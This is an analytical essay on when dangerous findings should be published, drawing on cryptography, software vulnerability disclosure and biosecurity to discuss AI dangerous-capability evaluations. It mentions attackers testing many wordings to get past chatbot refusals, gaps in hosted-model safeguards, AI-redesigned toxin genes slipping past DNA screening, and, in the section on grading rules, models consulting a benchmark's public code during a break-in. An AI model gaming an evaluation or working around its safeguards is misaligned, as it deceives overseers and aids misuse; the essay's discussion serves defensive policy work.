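IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s with advice from the NSA. The government published the cipher but kept the reasons for some of its details secret, and many cryptographers suspected a back door. Around 1990, Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method that tracks how small changes to a message alter the scrambled output. It worked well against several other ciphers but surprisingly badly against DES. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that the team had known about the method by 1974 and had strengthened DES against it. They kept quiet after discussions with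 the NSA, because publishing the design criteria would have revealed a technique that worked on many ciphers.

A closed group was therefore about 16 years ahead of the public, and the users of DES benefited without knowing it. But the secrecy left other designers unaware of the method, and FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese telecoms company NTT published in 1987, turned out to be highly vulnerable to it. The experts' secrecy also did not protect DES from its most obvious flaw, a 56-bit key that outside critics had called too short from the beginning. In 1998, a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key in 56 hours.

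### What AI has found in 2026

AI models can now find weaknesses in proposed cryptographic standards too. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme in a follow-up NIST competition. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find what two years of expert review had missed. For a small version that HAWK's designers had published as a challenge, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) gives the attack's running time as under four hours on one large server. The full-size version remained impractical to attack, but it would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would reduce the efficiency that was its main attraction. *AI and Crypto, Friends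 and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK.

Green finds it worrying that the attack applied familiar tools more thoroughly and used no fundamentally new mathematics. Green thinks there have never been enough people to examine even the older public-key problems exhaustively. Less prominent schemes get still less attention. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to examine published designs and found eight that failed at their stated settings or didn't deliver what their designers had claimed. Anyone could have found these mistakes, but apparently nobody had looked hard enough.

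The adopted standards have held up better. Mythos Preview also made an attack on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster, but an attacker would first need the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, and full AES has at least ten rounds. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A panel of outside cryptographers, which had seen the work two weeks earlier, judged that using the attack on the actual standards would take vastly more computation than older attacks that are already infeasible (CIRG, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security levels. The panel still expects the attack to improve, and advises users to combine schemes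 with different mathematical foundations.

A few days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a more serious finding. Their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies said that there was no immediate threat and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods.

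They also didn't name the affected systems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rumours that resulted, including fears that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had been briefed. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he told people to assume that the problem covered RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of public-key methods. Advice like this helps defenders decide what to replace first, but any rival laboratory can also use it to decide where to search.

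### How far the comparison applies to AI evaluations

Hall and colleagues draw three lessons from this history for AI. Designers should state precisely what a system does and does not protect against. Developers should invite outsiders to look for faults, act on their reports, and eventually let them publish. And because ordinary users can neither check the technology nor avoid it, they need institutions that make it trustworthy, such as public standards and independent audits.

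The first lesson applies to dangerous-capability evaluations. A company could state that its biology test covered novices with a month to spare, but not trained scientists or teams, without giving any of these groups a useful hint. The second lesson is harder to apply. Hall and colleagues write about transparency in AI generally and discuss misuse only briefly. They compare AI with tools such as encrypted messaging, which helps criminals but also protects dissidents and journalists, but far fewer people have an innocent use for a detailed account of the hardest steps in making a weapon.

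The comparison also fails because AES users still had secret keys after NIST published the standard, while an evaluator who publishes everything has no secret left. Private test questions are a little like a key, since the evaluator can replace them if they leak. Replacing them would deal with contamination, but it wouldn't take back any dangerous knowledge in the old ones. A threat model is even less like a key, because if it correctly identifies the hardest step in producing a virus, that step will still be the hardest after a leak.

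Publishing a new cipher gives attackers nothing to attack until somebody uses it. If someone breaks it before then, the only harm is embarrassment for its designers, so cryptographers can celebrate the break. A biological threat model describes weaknesses in human bodies and public health systems, which are already in use and can't be withdrawn like a proposed cipher. In this respect it resembles differential cryptanalysis in 1974, or the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding now. In both cases, people who knew of an attack on systems in use kept the details back. Internet companies do, however, have replacement standards ready, and the two AI developers plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027.

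Cryptographers can also check a break easily, since anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers the key. But someone who thinks a biology evaluation understates a model's abilities might have to help a novice do something dangerous to prove it. Time is another difficulty. The AES competition took about three years from the formal call to the choice of a winner, and the post-quantum competition took about eight to produce its first standards, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within months. A review that slow would have to concentrate on methods that evaluators reuse from one model to the next.

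Those methods are the part of an evaluation most like a cipher design. They include how evaluators choose a comparison group, mark answers without knowing who wrote them, handle disagreements between markers, and turn scores into a decision. Mistakes in any of these can make a dangerous model look safe, and knowing about them doesn't help an attacker build a weapon. In the bread test from the first section, for example, a score on two hundred questions has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A statistician who knows nothing about baking could point out that a model that scored 55% might not really be below a cut-off of 60%.

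Evaluators could also publish, at least in outline, how hard they tried. CIRG asks AI companies to report which ciphers resisted their models and how much effort went into each attempt, because a failed attack is reassuring only if the attackers were serious. The same is true when a model fails a biology test. Readers could judge the testers' effort from the number of attempts, the computing budget and the testers' qualifications, without seeing the prompts.

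Proxy tasks, which are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, resemble the weakened ciphers that researchers attack in place of the full versions. Full AES is public, so anyone can argue about whether an attack on seven rounds is good evidence about the security of all ten. But a reviewer can't judge whether a proxy task is a good substitute without knowing something about the dangerous task. Evaluators can publish the proxy task and its results, but they may have to keep some of the argument for its relevance private.

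Grading rules are harder to publish safely than cryptographic standards. Hall and colleagues point out that people tend to game a measure once they know that decisions depend on it, and say they know of no good parallel in security research. AES is no weaker when its users have read the standard, but a model's score can change when its developer, or the model itself, has read the marking scheme, as happened when OpenAI's models consulted a benchmark's public code during the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator can show the marking scheme to outside reviewers and still have good reason not to publish it while the test is in use.

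## When does publishing a weakness help defenders more than attackers?

When a weakness is published, defenders learn what to repair and attackers learn what to exploit. Security experts have long held that defenders usually gain more, but they argue mainly from experience. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, turned part of that belief into a mathematical model. In the model, openness helps defenders more than attackers when many people are looking for flaws and somebody can repair the ones they find. Both conditions usually hold for software, but for only some parts of an evaluation.

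### Who bothers to examine a closed system?

The model has two kinds of people who search systems for flaws. A good searcher reports a flaw so that the owner can fix it, while a bad one exploits it or sells it to someone who will. Each searcher chooses to examine one system or none. Examining a closed system has a cost, k, which covers the labour of working out an undocumented product and the risk that its maker will sue, while examining an open system is free.

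Whoever finds a flaw first wins the system. Searcher i's chance of winning is

pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / Σ w(sⱼ)

where s is a searcher's skill, w converts skill into a weight (more skill, more weight), and the sum covers everyone examining the same system. Two equally skilled searchers each have an even chance. A searcher with a weight of 2 who faces two rivals with weights of 1 also wins half the time.

Park and Park assume that good and bad searchers are equally skilled on the whole, but that a find is generally worth more to the bad ones. That seems reasonable for software. Bilge and Dumitras reported in *Before We Knew It* (2012) that a new flaw could sell for up to $250,000 on a secretive market, while programmes that bought flaws to build defences against them paid up to $10,000.

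In an example with invented numbers, a well-intentioned searcher and a malicious one are equally skilled. Finding a weakness is worth 30 to the well-intentioned searcher and 100 to the malicious one. Each chooses between an open system, which is free to examine, and a closed one.

| | Closed system costs 40 | Closed system costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad searcher, alone on the closed system | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
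| Bad searcher, sharing the open system | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 |
| Good searcher, alone on the closed system | 30 − 40 = −10 | 30 − 60 = −30 |
| Good searcher, sharing the open system | 30 ÷ 2 = 15 | 30 ÷ 2 = 15 |
| Outcome | Bad searcher takes the closed system, good searcher the open one | Both take the open system |

At a cost of 40, the good searcher would lose money by searching the closed system, so they stay with the open one. The bad searcher prefers the closed system and, as the only one searching it, is sure to find its flaw first. The cost deters only the searcher who would have reported the flaw. This selection effect is central to Park and Park's argument.

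At a cost of 60, obscurity works. Nobody examines the closed system, so its flaws do no harm, while the open system falls to the bad searcher half the time. Park and Park's result for two searchers accordingly requires a find to be worth at least 2k to the bad one. A value of 100 passes that test when k is 40 and fails it when k is 60. (In their version neither searcher knows which kind the other is, but the condition is the same.)

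In this example, obscurity stops working once a third searcher joins, even a good one. If all three shared the open system, the bad searcher's expected reward there would be 33, so it would do better to switch to the closed system, which is worth 40. If the closed system cost 90 to search, it would take 11 searchers in total to drive the bad one out of the open system. If it cost more than 100, no number of searchers would be enough, because even a certain find would be worth less than the cost.

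In the general version, the number of searchers varies at random around an average, and so does each searcher's motivation. Bad searchers still tend to value a find more than good ones, though some good searchers care a great deal and some bad ones very little. Park and Park show that in every equilibrium (a set of choices that no searcher would want to change alone), if somebody finds a flaw, that person is more likely to be good in the open system than in the closed one.

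That holds however few searchers there are, but it doesn't prove that the closed system is less safe, because nobody may look at it. This is very unlikely when there are many searchers. If five searchers on average choose a system, the chance that none does is below 0.7%. With enough searchers, the closed system is more likely than the open one to fall to an attacker, provided that the most motivated searchers are disproportionately bad.

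Park and Park estimate that between 6 and 4,303 searchers are enough, assuming that one in five is bad. Six are enough when the closed system is cheap to examine, searchers have similar skills, and bad searchers value a find twice as much as good ones on average. It takes 4,303 when the system is expensive to examine, skills vary widely, and good searchers are almost as motivated as bad ones. These are cautious upper limits, so the true numbers are probably lower.

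So many people search software for flaws that a valuable closed product will probably attract a malicious searcher. But few people want to build a biological weapon, and most of them lack the training and laboratory time to discover for themselves which step is hardest. Biological weapons may therefore be more like the two-person example at a cost of 60, where hiding the system protects it. A state weapons programme has the resources for a difficult search and may value the answer enough to use them. So the model gives some support to hiding a threat model from amateurs, but little reason to expect that a determined government won't work it out.

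Some of the model's simplifications also matter for evaluations. Park and Park treat a flaw as dealt with once a good searcher finds it, and don't model the repair. They also assume that examining a closed system costs good and bad searchers the same, but a company can invite researchers in, pay them and promise not to sue, which lowers the cost for them and not for strangers. The general proof also requires that at least some good searchers can examine open systems at no cost. If everyone faces even a small cost, the proof may fail for very large numbers of searchers, though Park and Park expect the result to hold at realistic numbers.

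### Available fixes and what attackers already know

Computer experts say there is no security through obscurity, while the military says loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004) contrasts these clichés in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a post announcing the paper *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. The paper explains that both can be right, because the answer depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. An army that published a map of its land mines would help the enemy enormously and learn almost nothing from outsiders. Publishing a program's source code helps attackers less, because flaws in software are hard to keep secret anyway, and it lets other programmers suggest repairs.

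*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) points out that one of Swire's variables is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Someone trying to get past a chatbot's refusals can test hundreds of wordings in an evening and see at once which ones work. Each attempt at laboratory work teaches an attacker much less. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices completed the core tasks even with eight weeks in a laboratory. When each attempt takes weeks and an attacker may not be able to tell why it failed, publishing the hardest step saves them a great deal of trial and error.

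*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the fullest list of conditions. For attackers, the conditions include whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Highly capable attackers gain little from a publication because they could have made the discovery themselves, and incapable ones gain little because they can't apply it. Those in between, in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", gain the most. The form of a publication changes who is in that zone. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that narrowly missed it, while finished code helps people who could never have written it.

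Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make about publishing. They reject the common argument that a paper makes no difference because somebody else will soon publish the same thing, since everyone in the field could argue this at the same time.

A disclosure helps defenders only if a fix exists and can reach the people who need it. In software, a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, which would have meant altering buildings all over the world by hand. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, although it would have been normal in computer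 security.

Some weaknesses have no good fix. Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV, so details of how to make a similar virus would help attackers and do little for anyone else. Defensive work can also help attackers directly. The team that built Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, also built a detector for them. They found that articles which got past the detector were harder to catch afterwards. Anyone with a copy of such a detector could use it to select articles that would escape notice.

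Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019 and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew on the comparison with software security, but to argue for immediate release. Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison misled both sides, because many misuses of AI exploit habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. However, they consider only the security benefits of publishing and leave out others, such as letting outsiders hold a laboratory to account, which is one of the main reasons to publish an evaluation.

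### What happened after real disclosures

Software is the only field with large datasets on this. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, and the security site SecurityFocus to study how long vendors took to fix flaws. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release an outstanding patch at any given moment. Vendors also fixed severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

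Publicity doesn't always make companies fix flaws faster, though. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports an analysis of 473 exploited flaws by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute. When researchers published working attack code before a patch existed, criminals got a head start and companies showed no greater urgency to fix the flaw. This doesn't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues, who measured how vendors responded to news of a flaw. Working code helps an attacker much more than news does, and apparently adds little pressure to fix the flaw. For an AI safeguard, the equivalent of publishing the news without the code would be to announce that the safeguard fails on some subject without printing the prompts that defeat it.

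*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares full disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor or security companies first. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 firms. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure also sped up countermeasures, since attackers give up on methods that have stopped working. They decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

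The totals are equal, but the effects differ between victims. A firm that can install a patch the same day benefits from learning of a flaw early, while a firm with one overworked administrator may be attacked before it installs the patch. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure encouraged attacks more when defenders had many other flaws to deal with, perhaps because attackers choose moments when defenders are busy.

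Bilge and Dumitraș studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the public knows about it. They searched download records from 11 million computers to find when malicious files associated with known flaws first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average, and up to 30 months. Dumitraș adds in *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* that these are minimum figures, because an attack may have begun before the first file in the records.

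After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. This increase is weaker evidence for secrecy than it seems, because the victims of the earlier, secret attacks had no defence, although most of those attacks hit only a few selected targets. Far more people attacked after disclosure, but defenders could install patches and anti-virus companies could recognise the files. Some of the extra attacks were presumably aimed at computers that were no longer vulnerable.

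That exchange can be worthwhile for software, where most individual attacks are survivable and most computers eventually get the patch. It would be terrible for a weapon that could kill thousands, because the newcomers would include people who could never have found the method themselves, and only one of them would need to succeed. The study also covers only flaws that attackers already had. If no attacker knows about a flaw, there are no attacks on it before publication, so the decision to publish depends heavily on how soon someone else would find it.

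For many years, it seemed reasonable to delay publishing a software flaw because others were unlikely to find it soon. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes research by the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, on a rare collection of privately held flaws. These had stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average, and the chance that an outsider would find a given one within a year was about 5.7%. On those figures, keeping a flaw secret for three months while its maker wrote a patch carried a fairly small risk.

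### The 90-day deadline

Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and keeping it secret. The finder reports the flaw privately to the product's maker, waits for a repair, and then publishes. Most finders also set a deadline and publish when it passes, even if the repair isn't finished. The wait denies attackers a head start, and the deadline keeps up the pressure on the maker that Arora and colleagues measured.

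The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. From 2021 the team gave vendors 90 days to write a patch and users up to 30 more to install it. On 13 November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, and will cut that to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI has undermined the old timetable. Attackers can now use language models to compare a program before and after a patch and find the flaw so quickly that Project Zero assumes they need roughly no time. Withholding the details after a patch is released therefore gives users "a false sense of secrecy". Other people, including criminals, are also more likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products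 where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also worried that programmers would rush to fix the flaws with deadlines and neglect worse ones, and that some companies would decide the deadline was impossible and stop trying. Project Zero is phasing in the change partly for these reasons. It rejected allowing more time for less severe flaws because severity affects how much damage an attacker can do but not whether the attacker will find the flaw.

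Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change. For flaws it reports from January 2027, the company will wait 30 days before disclosing severe ones and 45 days before disclosing the rest, down from 90. The company argues that the old norm was based on fixes being written at human speed and a second discovery being unlikely, and that neither is true any longer.

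Once a patch exists, Anthropic will still hold back full technical details for 30 days, while Project Zero sees little point in waiting. Project Zero's argument is stronger when the attacker is skilled and has a good model, and so can learn everything from the patch. A short delay may still hinder less capable attackers, although fewer of them will need a written explanation as AI tools improve. Even a vague hint may soon be enough for them to find an exploit. In the title of an August 2026 post cited by Park and Park, Anil Madhavapeddy claims that a rumour of a bug is already enough.

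Finding flaws has also become much quicker than fixing them. People still have to check each report, test the patch and deliver it, and Park and Park describe a growing backlog. Anthropic reported some severe flaws more than 90 days ago but has missed its own deadline for making them public, and is giving their maintainers another 30 days. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues on behalf of the software company Red Hat that the speed of AI shouldn't override a process that depends on people and trust. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI has five stages and lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

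Park and Park suggest that these changes strengthen their theorem. AI lets more people search for flaws, and it may make a flaw more valuable to attackers by making it easier to exploit. It may also discourage good searchers, who have less reason to report flaws that go unfixed. But that last effect also weakens the practical case for openness, because the theorem measures security by who finds a flaw first. If a good searcher's report sits in a queue for six months, users are still exposed.

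### Applying the conditions to AI evaluations

An evaluation of hacking skill may reveal a new flaw in real software. The evaluator can then follow the ordinary rules of coordinated disclosure, whether or not the rest of the test is published.

A gap in the safeguards of a hosted model is almost as easy to handle. The model runs on the developer's computers, so one change protects every user at once, and nobody has to install anything. Shevlane and Dafoe count this central control as a major advantage for defenders. The developer can also act fast. SecureBio tracked Claude Opus 5.5 and found a large change within a week in how it handled harmless biology prompts. An evaluator could reasonably report a gap privately, set a deadline of a few weeks, and publish afterwards.

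Repairing a safeguard is less clear-cut than repairing a program. A filter that blocks one wording of a dangerous request may miss another, and one broad enough to catch every wording may also turn away legitimate scientists. Project Zero publishes on schedule whether or not a fix works, because arguing with vendors about each fix takes too long. An evaluator who has found a way to get serious help with a biological weapon has a much stronger reason to test the repair before describing the weakness.

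Disclosure deadlines are of little use once a developer has released a model's weights for download. The developer can train a better version but can't recall the copies people already have, so a gap in the old version will be as useful to an attacker after 90 days as on the first day. If experts needed weeks to find the gap, publishing it gives attackers something they might never have found, without making existing copies any safer.

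Marshall and colleagues anonymised one weak spot in BioTIER. If all the models that share it were hosted, the team could tell the developers, wait for repairs and eventually publish the name. If even one capable model among them has released weights, it may never be safe to publish the name. The most useful time to look for such gaps is therefore before a developer releases the weights, while a private report can still change the model.

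A threat model may also describe weaknesses in public health, such as a disease that has no vaccine or an outbreak that hospitals would be slow to recognise. Developing a vaccine or building a surveillance network can take years, and many countries would have to pay for it. Park and Park's theorem doesn't support publishing these weaknesses, because a good searcher who finds one can't get it repaired promptly. Evaluators can privately tell the few organisations that could start the repair, such as health agencies and vaccine developers. Those organisations may need some public pressure to act, but an evaluator can say that a country is badly prepared for outbreaks without saying which outbreak would be worst.

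Secrecy may not protect such a weakness for long, either. Anthropic shortened its deadlines because a second discovery had become more likely and fixes had become faster. Better models may well make a second discovery more likely in biology too, by helping an attacker work out the hardest step without seeing an evaluator's threat model. But AI can't yet deliver a vaccine to millions of people at the speed of a software update. Keeping a threat model secret may therefore give defenders less time than before, though they still need about as much.

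## How do biology and nuclear physics handle results too dangerous to publish in full?

Biologists and nuclear physicists sometimes discover dangers that, unlike software flaws, can't be patched. A working bomb design, for example, will keep working. Both fields have therefore tried publishing only part of a result, delaying publication, or limiting who can read it. They have been doing this for much longer than AI evaluators have, with mixed success.

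### Leaving out the dangerous part

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to learn whether that could change and what warning signs to look for.

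The US government, which had helped pay for the work, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to examine the papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never recommended this before, and its advice was not binding. Under a 1985 policy, the government either classifies basic research or leaves it unrestricted.

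Health officials needed the same details that might help an attacker, because someone testing samples from sick poultry has to know which mutations to worry about. The journals were willing to cut details from the papers if the government could find a way to get the full versions to people with a good reason to read them. The government never found one, partly because of legal obstacles such as export controls. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better. The board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

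Redaction could not have hidden the main idea, because Fouchier had described the results at a conference in September 2011 and newspapers around the world had then reported that such a virus was possible. The dispute delayed the papers by several months, and flu researchers voluntarily suspended this kind of experiment for about a year. No known attack has drawn on either paper, although very few people would have had the skill to use them. Some publishers began checking papers earlier. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) describes how the American Society for Microbiology, which publishes several journals, set up a committee after the dispute to flag papers that could be misused.

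Redaction went more smoothly in 2013, when researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. After consulting federal agencies, they withheld only the toxin's gene sequence from their papers until a treatment was available, and the journal agreed.

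Other laboratories needed the withheld material to check the claim. In 2015, almost two years after the first announcement, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published tests showing that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The secrecy had protected the public from a much smaller danger than the authors believed, and had slowed the people who could have corrected them. An evaluator with an alarming result can reduce this risk by asking a second team to test it confidentially before announcing anything.

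### The DNA-screening repair

Laboratories usually order the DNA they need from companies, many of which use software to compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous genes. AI design tools can now give a protein a very different sequence while possibly keeping its function. The gene for a dangerous protein redesigned this way might get past the software.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker tried this with a known toxin while preparing for a workshop on AI safety. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, they sent the rewritten sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed screening. The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council brought the team's paper to the workshop and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

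The team decided to treat the discovery like an unpatched software flaw. As Horvitz recounts in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially for ten months with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and government officials to measure the weakness and write patches. They announced the problem about two years after finding it, and only after the patches were widely in use. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that the patches greatly improved detection of the rewritten sequences most likely to work.

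This case was much easier to handle than H5N1 because the weakness was in software. A few screening tools check orders for many suppliers, so the team could reach most of the defenders privately. But the fix helps only if somebody screens the order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the latest US screening rules apply only to federally funded science, and that Congress would have to extend them to everyone else.

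The people the team consulted disagreed about how much to publish once the repair was out. Some wanted everything released so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others thought the methods would help anyone trying to evade screening. The team compromised by sorting its data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software itself. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, manages the restricted tiers. Researchers who want access give their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement in which they promise confidentiality, among other terms.

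IBBIS can release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft's team provided an endowment to pay for the system indefinitely. Microsoft believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally accept such an arrangement. In 2012, the journals were willing to redact the flu papers but had nobody to run a system like this.

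The team has since used the same system for a second set of data. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested whether the repaired tools would still catch rewritten genes that a customer ordered in short pieces. Two of the four tools did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, though upgraded versions of both did better. The paper identifies the tools' makers only by number, and researchers must apply to IBBIS for the supporting data. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues warn that comparing sequences will stop working if AI tools become able to design proteins different enough from natural ones, and that no replacement is ready.

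In a related study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues avoided most of the secrecy by using harmless proteins as stand-ins. They tested in the laboratory whether rewritten versions of these proteins still worked. Wittmann and colleagues take the results as evidence that current tools may not be able to disguise a protein well enough to evade the repaired software while keeping the protein functional.

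It is less clear how well the access system serves outsiders. The follow-up paper doesn't report how many people have applied for the earlier data or how many IBBIS has turned away. People who work for screening companies helped write it, and Tessa Alexanian, who worked at IBBIS, co-wrote both papers. This overlap is understandable in a small field, but a sceptic who wants to check the results must apply to an organisation that helped produce them.

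Screening companies have also begun to coordinate more formally. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, explain that the same weakness tends to affect several tools, so their makers have to respond together. A consortium hosted by IBBIS has already handled a second case, has drawn up data-sharing agreements based on those used in computer security, and is setting up a permanent working group. However, it has little money. Manifund's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)* (2026), a funding appeal, says the consortium could use up to $75,000 more, partly to cope with late payments from members. The endowment pays for sharing the Microsoft team's data, but the rest of the work depends on continued fundraising.

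### The public warning about mirror life

Sometimes the people who most need to hear about a danger are scattered across a field. Many molecules in living things come in a left-handed or right-handed form, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and argued that nobody should make them without strong evidence that they were safe. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages.

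The researchers who warned about mirror bacteria decided what to publish, and they made the basic danger completely public. They had good reason to, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, and doing so would probably take skilled scientists at least another decade of expensive work. They had to persuade those scientists to stop, and a private warning could not have reached all of them or their funders. One of the researchers who gave the warning, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that research.

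The warning also created an attention hazard by alerting any future attacker to an unusually dangerous possibility. Whether it was worth that risk depends on whether laboratories and governments use the time they have gained. The US government has since banned federal funding for work that creates mirror organisms. However, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that no government has passed a law against the research and that scientists disagree about a ban at this stage.

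### Stopping the experiment instead of the paper

The mirror-organism ban is part of the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which in July replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research. The policy prohibits federal funding for research that could cause serious harm by making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it to spread. An independent board reviews any project that might fall into one of these categories before the government decides whether to fund it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

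The policy leaves publication largely to scientists and journals. It suggests that journals consider reviewing risky papers more closely, and a project's safety plan may include warning a publisher in advance. Most of the control comes before the experiment, when stopping the work would also prevent the paper. The 2011 flu studies would almost certainly fall under the funding ban today. Work done purely on computers is exempt unless it involves countries or organisations on a US list of concern, so the policy doesn't prohibit most AI evaluations.

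Reviewing research before it begins avoids the problem of the H5N1 dispute, in which the board had to judge results that already existed. But a reviewer has to guess what an experiment will find, and a mistake can block useful work. According to 虎嗅网, 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the broad definitions will hinder the response to future outbreaks.

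The definitions are broad partly because the government has stopped relying on a list of dangerous organisms. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, recommend a similar change for AI evaluations, with testers asking what a model can help someone do and not just whether it knows about particular pathogens. Lists are clear, but they can miss new dangers and make people feel safer than they are. A rule based on judgement covers more cases, but researchers may not know in advance whether they are breaking it.

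US law restricts who may possess certain dangerous organisms but not who may read their genetic sequences, many of which are in public databases (EBRC, 2026). Some scientists are more worried about this now that the data can train AI models. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to control certain biological data the way hospitals control health records. The plan would sort data into five levels, loosely modelled on laboratory safety levels. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes graded access to the tools as well.

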